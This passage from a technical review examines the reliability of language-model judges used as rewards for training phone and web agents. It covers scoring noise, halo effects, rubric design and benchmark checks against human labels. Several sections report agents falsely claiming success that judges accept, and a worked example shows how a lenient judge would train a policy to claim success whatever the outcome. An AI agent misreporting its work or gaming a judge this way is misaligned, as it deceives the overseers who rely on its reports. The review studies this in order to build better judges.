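The stronger judge, Flash, was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so almost half of its scores fell on two of the eleven levels. If pairs were drawn at random from the whole collection, only about 15% would tie at one of those two levels. But half of the pairs within groups tied, because attempts from the same starting state tend to end the same way.

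Even among the pairs it did not tie, Flash ordered only about 61% correctly, which follows from its overall accuracy of 55.3% with half the pairs tied. All of these figures somewhat understate how well the judges did, because the simulation withholds its landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, and the judges' instructions did not mention this. The omission affects all three methods, though, and ranking still beat scoring by 7 points for one judge and 10 for the other.

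Ranking has a practical drawback for phone agents, because the judge would have to read four runs and all their screenshots in one call. Long inputs can also make comparisons unreliable. When Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B compare two videos, swapping their order changed the verdict on 79% of pairs without a rubric and 56% with one.

Ranking doesn't help much either when the attempts are nearly equal. Yu also trained a policy on Flash-Lite's rankings, adding a requirement to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs. But almost every attempt early in training crashes, so the judge had to compare crashes. The policy didn't learn to land in any of the five training runs. After Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, the policy landed 27% of the time, compared with 92% when it trained on perfect comparisons.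 On crashes of similar severity, the judge was right 53% of the time.

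## Repeated-scoring and rewording tests of judges

Gu and colleagues' claims about variance and drift depend on whether a judge would give the same run the same score again. Some researchers test this by sending a judge the same output and prompt many times, which measures grader variance. Others change the wording or order of the rubric while keeping its meaning, which measures one kind of drift. Nearly all of these tests use short texts, whereas a phone run can include more than a dozen screenshots.

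### Scoring the same output again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. In one test, the models judged whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, they read pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

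| Judge | Summaries | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The usual threshold for good agreement is an alpha of 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Human raters didn't agree well with one another on these conversations either (alpha 0.48), so many of the pairs may have had no clear winner. Because the MT-Bench verdicts are comparisons, we can't use them to estimate how much a score from 0 to 4 would vary.

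The judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. All three rated fluency inconsistently, but DeepSeek and Qwen3 rated coherence and factual accuracy fairly consistently. Like a correlation, alpha can be low simply because the items are alike, and most of the summaries may be about equally fluent.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the noise in scores more directly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, scoring every answer 50 times. Variation within questions accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. Its standard deviation was about 0.6 points, so an answer that got an 8 could easily have got a 9.

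The 44.7% probably includes differences between the two judges or the two answers as well as noise, because it is higher than the figure for either judge alone. Yagubyan's intraclass correlations put noise at 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The answers were also chosen to be good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, so their quality varied little and noise made up a larger share of the variance than it would for answers of mixed quality. But GRPO also often compares attempts of similar quality, so the narrow range is a reasonable stand-in for a rollout group.

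Much of the noise comes from sampling, the randomness in how a model chooses words, which can be turned off by setting the temperature to 0. Yagubyan also asked the judges which of the two answers was better. At temperature 1, about 13% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 14% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's usual verdict on that pair. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's servers, where small rounding differences can alter the output. But the order of the answers also varied at random, so a bias toward whichever answer came first could explain some of these changes.

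Turning off sampling makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of getting a verdict on the summaries, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | One call, with sampling | One call, no sampling | Majority of three calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
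| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but none of the drops is larger than the normal variation between runs. The benefit of voting is clearer, since for DeepSeek and Qwen3 the majority vote did better than the best of the three single calls.

A judge can repeat its scores consistently and still be inaccurate, so a repeatability check alone can't validate it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a 0 to 100 scale. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34 respectively, although the nine human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another. Llama's scores were also 23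 points too high on average.

Repeating only the judge's call also misses variation from earlier steps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an interactive judge for web pages written by a coding agent. One model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and other actions, a program carries them out in a browser and records the result, and another model scores frames from the recording along with the code. Repeating the whole process could change the score because the agent wrote a different page, the browser rendered it differently, or the judge assessed the same recording differently. Repeating the final call alone measures just the last of these sources of variation. The Qwen Team has the planner write all its actions at once, partly because choosing them one by one would let errors build up and make the scores less stable.

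Phone runs have a similar problem. If the emulator takes a screenshot before a page has loaded, a finished task can look unfinished, and a perfectly consistent judge will give it the same wrong score every time.

### Errors that survive averaging

*LLM Judges as Raters* separates the random variation between a judge's repeated scores from the errors that persist across them. Its author, Sunkavalli, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. Twelve models from four providers then scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each scoring consisted of five scores of up to 200 points, for a total out of 1,000. The table breaks down the variance in the totals and shows how each part would affect GRPO if a single judge scored every run in a group.

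| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect within a rollout group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays on the same topic differ | 56.7% | The useful signal, plus any bias that all the judges share |
| Topics differ | 3.5% | Cancels |
| Some judges are more severe than others | 16.7% | Cancels, unless scores reach the end of the scale |
| Some judges are more severe on certain topics | 1.0% | Cancels |
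| A judge consistently rates a particular essay higher or lower than other judges do | 14.3% | Remains after averaging |
| A judge's score changes when it is asked again | 7.8% | Shrinks with averaging |

Averaging five calls would reduce the repeat noise from 7.8% to about 1.6% but would not reduce the 14.3%, which is more worrying for training because the policy can learn to exploit it.

Sunkavalli measures a judge's consistency with itself as

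φ(k) = V_essay / (V_essay + V_repeat / k)

where V_essay is the variance between essays, V_repeat is the judge's repeat variance and k is the number of calls averaged. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one call and the other three with two. The formula leaves out severity and a judge's lasting opinions of particular essays, so a high value doesn't mean that the scores are right. It also depends on how much the essays differ. With the average variances in this study, φ is about 0.88 for one call. If attempts at a phone task were only half as spread out as these essays, the same noise would bring it down to about 0.65.

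Sampling caused between 38% and 100% of the variance in repeated scores, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to 0 removed that noise but changed no judge's average score by more than nine points out of 1,000, so a judge's severity hardly depended on sampling.

The judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. Severity matters a great deal when the pass mark is fixed. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the more severe judges.

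Repeated scoring with one model version also can't show how scores will change when the provider replaces it. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, the largest shift among the five version changes. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. A team training a phone agent could rescore a fixed set of stored runs for the same purpose, although it would need to test how many are enough. It should also keep the judge's original scores, because a provider can withdraw a model, as happened to one of the twelve judges during the study.

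### When one impression affects every dimension

Halo is a rater's tendency to let one impression influence its scores on several dimensions. Suppose a phone agent opens four wrong pages but ends on a screen that shows the right product in the cart. Because of that ending, a judge may score the run highly for coherence as well as completion, even though the designer included the coherence score to penalise such detours.

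Halo also makes averaging across dimensions less effective. If n dimension scores each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If each of five dimension scores has error variance σ², their average has an error variance of 0.20σ² when the errors are independent and 0.45σ² when their pairwise correlation is 0.31. Five scores from one call can therefore contain much less information than five independent scores. Normalising each reward separately, as in GDPO, doesn't solve this, because if three of four rewards mostly reflect the same impression, that impression still gets about three quarters of the total weight.

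The 0.31 comes from Sunkavalli's test of six of the cheaper judges. It is the median correlation between a judge's five scores after a statistical model removes the effects of the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each dimension in a separate call reduced it to 0.16. If these figures represent correlated errors, separate calls would lower the error variance of the average by about a quarter but require five times as many calls.

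People show halo too, and it is unclear whether language models show more. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it compared judges of Portuguese essays with human raters of English ones. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same dimensions, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the result depends heavily on how the statistical model is set up.

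Mobile-R1's judge returns one number for both dimensions, so its scores can't be used to measure any halo effect between them. Asking for a separate number for each dimension would make the effect measurable but wouldn't remove it.

### Changing the wording

Yagubyan tested two versions of a prompt on ten questions, with 20 verdicts per question from each judge. The answer a judge usually preferred changed in 5 of the 20 pairings of judge and question. Chance probably accounts for about one of these changes, because a majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 in the main experiment about 97% of the time. The other changes are hard to attribute to wording alone, because the second version also added step-by-step instructions.

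In the essay study, Sunkavalli tested whether judges kept the same order from lenient to severe when the rubric was paraphrased. They mostly did in Portuguese, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89 between the two orders, but much less so in English, at 0.56. Replacing the five separate scores with one overall score changed some judges' severity considerably, with shifts relative to the human scores ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations on the same essays. Changing the number of dimensions in a rubric is therefore likely to change how severely a judge scores.

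The Qwen Team's test is closer to agent runs because the judge sees screenshots. In *The Verification Horizon*, two Qwen models judged web pages that eight coding models had written for 671 tasks. For each task, the judge received screenshots and source code and scored about 26 checklist items from 0 to 10. A stricter prompt lowered the scores and spread them out more, but the ranking of the eight models didn't change. Switching judges changed the order of at most one pair.

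These rankings average over hundreds of tasks, so errors on individual pages can cancel out. On single pairs of pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would agree half the time if there were no ties, so ties probably account for many of the misses. GRPO compares runs of a single task, so a stable ranking of models is weak evidence that rewording the rubric would leave the training signal unchanged.

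### Locking the rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS to keep a judge from interpreting the same rubric differently from one call to the next. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The system saves this version and uses it unchanged for every text in the task.
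2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and supplies quotations as evidence. Where possible, a program checks that each quotation really appears in the text.
3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples combines the results into one score. A further adjustment matches the distribution of these scores to the human one.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four judge models on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short descriptions generated from data. Its scores agreed with human scores better than those of four other methods in 14 of the 16 pairings of judge model and dataset, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa.

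The rewording test used GPT-4o-mini with the original rubric, a reversed version and a paraphrase. RULERS' agreement with people stayed fairly steady, while methods that gave the judge the rubric directly tended to vary more. The difference was smaller for the data descriptions, which had a simple rubric. Another method that, like RULERS, adjusts scores after the judge has answered was also somewhat steadier than the rest, so part of RULERS' stability may come from the adjustment and not from locking. Steady agreement with people doesn't guarantee steady scores, because two wordings can produce different errors but the same kappa.

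The most direct test of holding the criteria constant removed the locked checklist and had the judge interpret the original rubric each time. It kept as much of the other steps as possible. The last column is calculated from the two published standard errors, treating the samples as independent.

| Texts | Kappa, full system | Kappa, without locking | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
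| Argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.677 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| English learners' essays | 0.529 | 0.505 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.614 | 0.548 | 0.066 | 0.050 |

Each drop is less than two standard errors, but they average 0.045 with a standard error of about 0.022, so locking probably helps a little. On the argumentative essays, the published standard error is about eight times larger without locking than with it, which suggests that the version without locking was tested on far fewer essays. If so, part of that drop could come from the choice of essays.

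Kappa measures agreement with people, so even a clear drop wouldn't establish that the unlocked judge drifts. Hong and colleagues could test that by scoring the same texts under several wordings, with and without locking, and comparing how much each text's score changes. Locking also doesn't remove variation in the first step, because RULERS fixes whichever checklist that step produces. When they had GPT-4o build the checklist three times for each dataset, the checklists kept the intended dimensions but varied considerably in the kind of evidence they required.

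The test also doesn't address Mobile-R1's claim that fixed dimensions limit drift, because both versions of RULERS start from the same fixed rubric. Mobile-R1's judge reads its fixed prompt anew on every call, so it is more like the version without locking. Testing that claim would require comparing fixed dimensions with ones that change from task to task.

RULERS would need some changes to work on phone runs, because a program can't confirm a judge's description of a screenshot as easily as it can find a quotation in an essay. The judge could instead cite a step number and the action taken, which a program could check against the log. People would also have to score a couple of hundred runs for the regression.

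### Simpler prompts against more structure

A comparison from the research organisation RAND provides contrary evidence. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one call. Of the other four, one had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, one judged listed items in separate calls, one turned the rubric into a weighted tree of criteria, and one used the DSPy software to search for a better prompt.

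The judges scored student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and logs of agents ordering DNA through a company's software interface. The table shows the average distance from expert scores as a percentage of the scale, averaged over the five judges. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
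| One call with the rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| One call per item | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Tree of criteria | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Prompt tuned by DSPy | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

A single call with the rubric did best on three of the four. On the biology answers, separate calls helped the smaller models but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default and separate calls as an option for small models or long lists of criteria.

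The tree of criteria resembles RULERS' checklist, since a model built it once and the judges then used it unchanged, but the tree had a higher error than the plain rubric for every judge on both datasets. The most obvious difference is that RULERS used 200 human-scored examples to learn how to combine its results, while Dev and colleagues set their weights using 85 artificial examples. Much of RULERS' advantage may therefore depend on human scores. When its simplest rival, a single overall score, received the same kind of adjustment, the gap shrank by between a third and just over half. However, that rival could supply only one number to the regression, while RULERS supplied several.

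RAND's result suggests that a designer should try one clear prompt before building anything more complicated. It is not evidence against using a fixed rubric, because the plain rubric was fixed too. Dev and colleagues assumed that scores would hardly vary at temperature 0 and scored each item only once, so they did not measure how much scores change between repeated runs.

The agent logs are the closest match to phone runs in any of these tests, with up to tens of thousands of tokens each. An expert scored each of the 70 logs from 0 to 6, and GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric was off by an average of only 0.23 points. The logs contained text and no screenshots, so this accuracy may not carry over to phone agents. The accuracy may also reflect how similar the expert's scores were. With the prompts that DSPy produced, four of the five judges had exactly the same error, 18.8% of the scale, probably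 because those prompts led all four to give nearly every log the same score. If so, a judge that couldn't tell the logs apart would be off by only about 1.1 points out of 6.

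## Checks of judges against human labels on agent runs

Checking a judge's scores is slow because people have to grade the same runs themselves. Gu and colleagues checked only 30 runs this way, but several larger checks now exist. In most of them, people label whether a run succeeded, so these checks test Mobile-R1's task completion dimension more directly than its coherence dimension.

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents, and 12 judges then graded the same runs. No judge had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. The checking programs that came with the tasks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the real successes. One program, for example, rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of just the name of a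 park.

The judges often accepted an agent's own account of what it had done. In one office task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase.

Lù and colleagues also had their judges report unintended side effects and repetitive loops in the same call. Given a screenshot of the final page, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% for success, 92.3% for loops and 6.6% for side effects. It found only 18.5% of the runs with loops. Side effects were rare, which makes high precision harder to reach, but the gap in precision is still a reason to check each rubric dimension separately.

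### Unfinished tasks that pass

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested newer judges on a wider range of software. The benchmark has 1,019 runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, some of them 100 steps long. Three annotators labelled each run independently. They disagreed on a quarter of the cases, which two senior reviewers then either settled or discarded. In the final set, 43% of the runs are successes.

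Sun and colleagues gave each of 27 judges the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. They also reported results on 284 hard runs; the annotators had disagreed on most of them. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Correct verdicts, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
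| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would do as well on them as Claude Opus 4.8.

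A language model sorted the judges' errors into types, and people checked the results. Accepting an unfinished task as a success made up two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. Across all judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. The benchmark has more failures than successes, but that alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.3 to one.

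GPT-4o, which Mobile-R1 used as its judge, accepted 31% of the failed runs and 83% of the hard ones. Those rates may not apply to Mobile-R1, because its judge reads every screenshot and can give partial credit. More screenshots would probably not help much, though, since accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend, when Sun and colleagues varied the number from one to 16.

The text mattered far more, because removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely mainly on the agent's account, which is why they accept confident false claims, even though the study's prompt warned them that the history might wrongly claim success. Hiding the reasoning but keeping the actions still lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so that doesn't look like a solution either.

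A lenient judge is most harmful when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10 of 100 attempts. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates on the full benchmark would accept about 10 successes and 28 failures, so nearly three quarters of the rewarded runs would be failures. Even with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, about half of the rewarded runs would be failures.

### Why the group mean doesn't remove this leniency

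Subtracting the group mean removes a judge's leniency only if that leniency raises every score in the group by the same amount. Suppose four runs of a shopping task deserve scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and only the last run ends with a false statement that the phone is in the cart.

| Run | Deserved score | Advantage | All scores one level too high | Advantage | False claim raises one score by two levels | Advantage |
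| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly finished | 3 | +1.51 | 4 | +1.51 | 3 | +0.90 |
| Partly finished | 2 | +0.30 | 3 | +0.30 | 2 | −0.30 |
| Failed, no claim | 1 | −0.90 | 2 | −0.90 | 1 | −1.51 |
| Failed, claims success | 1 | −0.90 | 2 | −0.90 | 3 | +0.90 |

Shifting every run's score by the same amount has no effect on training. Raising only the score of the run that falsely claims success makes training reinforce the false claim as strongly as the best run. It also raises the group's mean, so the partly finished run becomes less likely and the run that failed without claiming success gets a larger penalty. If every run eventually ends with such a claim, the bias will be shared and will cancel again, but by then the policy will have learned to claim success whether or not it succeeded.

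*OSReward* doesn't test this in training, and its runs come from different agents, not from rollout groups. In its tests, asking a judge again at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Voting can reduce that kind of noise, but the best judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote of three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge.

Training a judge to catch failures worked better. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 examples in which several strong judges agreed, then trained it further on false successes. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of successes it accepted on the full benchmark fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. They estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for a modest training run, would cost about $68 with this judge and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

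The judges were less accurate at grading how well a successful run had gone. Annotators had rated these runs on three levels for efficiency (few wasted steps) and two for alignment (no actions outside the request). GPT-5.5, the best judge overall, averaged 68.2% correct across the efficiency levels and 58.7% across the alignment levels. Giving every run the same rating would score 33% on efficiency and 50% on alignment, so GPT-5.5 was well above that baseline only on efficiency. Mobile-R1's coherence dimension combines similar qualities, so its judge may be better at noticing wasted steps than irrelevant ones.

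Sun and colleagues also say that judges rank these quality levels better than they score them, which would help GRPO. Their evidence is that GPT-5.5 got 66.7% on AUC, a ranking measure, compared with 63.5% for its ratings. But chance is 50% for AUC and about 42% for the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that judges are better at ranking.

### Four faults in written rubrics

*OSReward* used one fixed prompt for every task. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge that writes a new rubric for each web task (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). While developing it, they found four recurring faults in the rubrics that a language model wrote.

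The model that wrote the rubrics added criteria that the tasks didn't require. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by the performers. The early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The fix was to tell the model to include only what the task requires. A run that had failed with 5 of 9 points under the early rubric passed with 5 of 6 under the revised one.

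Some rubrics counted one error several times. For example, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and reported a net worth for him. A rubric whose criteria depend on one another would take off points for both steps. The revised rubric penalises the wrong choice, but judges the second step by what the agent believed at that point.

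The early version also wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call. Because the model had the run as input, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues split the two steps into separate calls, and the call that writes the rubric now receives only the task. This also lets all the runs in a GRPO rollout group share one rubric. Otherwise the judge might hold each run to a different standard.

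The last fault concerns criteria that apply only in some circumstances. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a note that no such flight existed. The revised rubric marks the price criterion as conditional and leaves it out of the total if there are no such flights. In the published example there were flights, and the run scored 10 out of 13. With no flights, the four points for the price would not have counted, and the same run would have scored 9 out of 9. On a live website, two runs in the same group could have different totals because availability changed between them.

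Rosset and colleagues also score each rubric twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with screenshots, so that a difference between the two scores exposes claims the screenshots don't support. For each criterion, the judge looks at the most relevant screenshots from anywhere in the run. Judging this way takes many model calls. One typical run with 47 screenshots took 65, so a group of four such runs would take about 260.

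### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier returns two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available

Both totals cover only the criteria that apply. The outcome score is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Mobile-R1's single number can't show that the process went well but the outcome failed.

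Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs, 140 labelled by their own staff and 106 by outside annotators. Each cell gives the result for the staff set first.

| Judge | Kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
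| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Some of the Universal Verifier's strictness comes from GPT-5.2, which was also strict in *OSReward*. Switching the two older judges to GPT-5.2 made them accept fewer failures but reject more successes. The Universal Verifier still has the highest kappa on both sets, so its design also helps. However, it rejects nearly a third of real successes, so using only its outcome verdict as the reward would produce extra ties at zero.

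Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably too high. Rosset and colleagues repeatedly tested it on the 140 staff-labelled runs while developing it. The outside annotators graded their runs once before and once after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and the kappa of 0.58 uses the second set of labels. With the first set, kappa was 0.39.

Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. This holds for process labels even when the annotators haven't seen the verifier's verdict. The verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.43, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how they gave the label. For outcome labels, the claim holds only after the annotators have seen the verdict. Their first outcome labels agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, which was higher than the verifier's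 agreement with them.

Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure, matching the verifier's verdict. Many of those 31 corrections may be right. For example, one annotator had passed a run meant to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting several conditions, and the verifier pointed out a cheaper one still visible in the results. But annotators may also defer to a detailed explanation, and this design can't distinguish deference from the correction of real mistakes. A third group could settle this by reviewing the disputed runs without knowing who had given which verdict.

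### How much of the gain came from the rubric

Over 32 experiments in three weeks, the verifier's outcome kappa on the staff set rose from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to rubric design alone, but they call this estimate anecdotal. It comes from the order in which they made their changes. A firmer estimate would require removing the rubric rules from the finished system and measuring how much agreement fell.

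To test how much the choice of rubric writer matters, six models other than GPT-5.2 scored the runs with their own rubrics and again with GPT-5.2's. Using GPT-5.2's rubrics raised kappa by an average of only 0.02 for outcomes and 0.05 for process scores. The choice of scoring model mattered more. With the same rubrics, outcome kappa ranged from 0.54 for GPT-4o to 0.74 for GPT-5.1. All the models wrote their rubrics from the same instructions, so those instructions may have produced much of the gain.

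Writing a rubric for each task also adds a source of noise that a fixed rubric like Mobile-R1's doesn't have. With identical prompts, the verifier's outcome kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, and Rosset and colleagues attribute this to random differences in the rubrics it wrote. Using the same rubric for every run in a rollout group would keep those differences from affecting comparisons between the runs, but a poor rubric would then distort all of their scores.

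### Comparing scoring formats

Many benchmarks use a simpler format, with a separate pass or fail for each criterion. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has about six criteria for each of its 200 long web tasks. The judge checks each criterion in a separate call that includes every screenshot and action. On 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, its verdicts on single criteria agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.79. For whole tasks, counted as passed only when every criterion was met, kappa was 0.85, compared with 0.51 for an existing judge that gives one overall verdict. That gap may overstate the benefit of the format, because the annotators graded the listed criteria, which the overall judge doesn't use.

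The judge was right on 92.3% of criteria and 92.6% of tasks. If its errors were independent, it would get all six criteria right in about 62% of runs. Many of these errors don't change the task result because a run must pass every criterion, so a mistake on one makes no difference when the run fails another, but a reward that gives partial credit would include all of them.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, use the same kind of judge for tasks on a simulated personal computer, but they weight the criteria:

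score = w_1·s_1 + … + w_N·s_N

Each s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the weights add up to 1. Six equally weighted criteria allow seven different scores, and unequal weights allow up to 64, so a judge that only answers yes or no can still produce fine-grained scores. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 55.4% of the tasks and had an average score of 81.8%. It therefore averaged about 59% on the tasks it didn't fully complete, where an all-or-nothing score would have given zero. *MYPCBENCH* relies on the human check in *Odysseys* for evidence that the judge is reliable, but that check covered different tasks and didn't test any weights.

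*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, is the closest match to Mobile-R1's setting. On 100 runs, the judge's pass/fail verdicts agreed with people's on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of tasks (kappa 0.94).

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures which values an agent's actions favour, not whether the agent finishes a task. Each rubric item is scored from 0 to 2, with an anchor describing the observable behaviour at each level. Items are weighted, and an agent's score for a value depends on its weighted total as a share of the highest possible total, so a 1 earns half of an item's weight. Psychologists proofread every rubric and rewrote unsound items.

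Exact agreement is harder to reach on scales with more levels. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale gave the same score as experts on 66.7% of items, but was within one level on 98.5%. Its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84, in the middle of the range for pairs of experts (0.74 to 0.90).

| Source | Material | Format | Exact agreement | Kappa |
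| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *iPrefBench* | Phone runs | Pass/fail per criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| *Odysseys* | Web runs | Pass/fail per criterion | 92.3% | 0.79 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Scientific laws | Five levels | 66.7% | 0.84 (quadratic) |
| Mobile-R1 | Phone runs | 0 to 4 for the whole run | 70% | 0.92 (quadratic) |

These figures can't show which format is best, because the tasks, judges and kinds of kappa all differ. A fair comparison would have people and one judge grade the same runs in every format. It should also include whole rollout groups, which these checks mostly lack.

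Rosset and colleagues' test of the Universal Verifier shows how turning graded scores into pass or fail can affect agreement. Pairs of annotators gave process scores between 0 and 1 that differed by 0.21 on average and had a correlation of 0.62. When scores of at least 0.8 counted as a pass, the annotators' kappa was only 0.36, because a modest difference between scores near 0.8 could change the label. The verifier's graded scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the annotators' scores, close to the 0.62 between annotators.

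Lù and colleagues tested a judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or 5 as a success. It had the lowest precision of the 12 judges, at 52.5%, but it also used a different model from most of the others and was given text summaries of the pages, so the cut-off may not be the cause. GRPO can use graded scores directly, so a designer who has them doesn't need a cut-off.

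## Training experiments on score levels and normalisation

A scale on which a judge agrees well with people won't necessarily train the best policy. Finding the best scale for training requires training the same policy with each scale and keeping everything else the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, comparing true/false verdicts with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10.

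Their policies answered open-ended medical and scientific questions and didn't operate software. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and the judge checked every criterion in a separate call. The reward was

r = (w_1·v_1 + … + w_K·v_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

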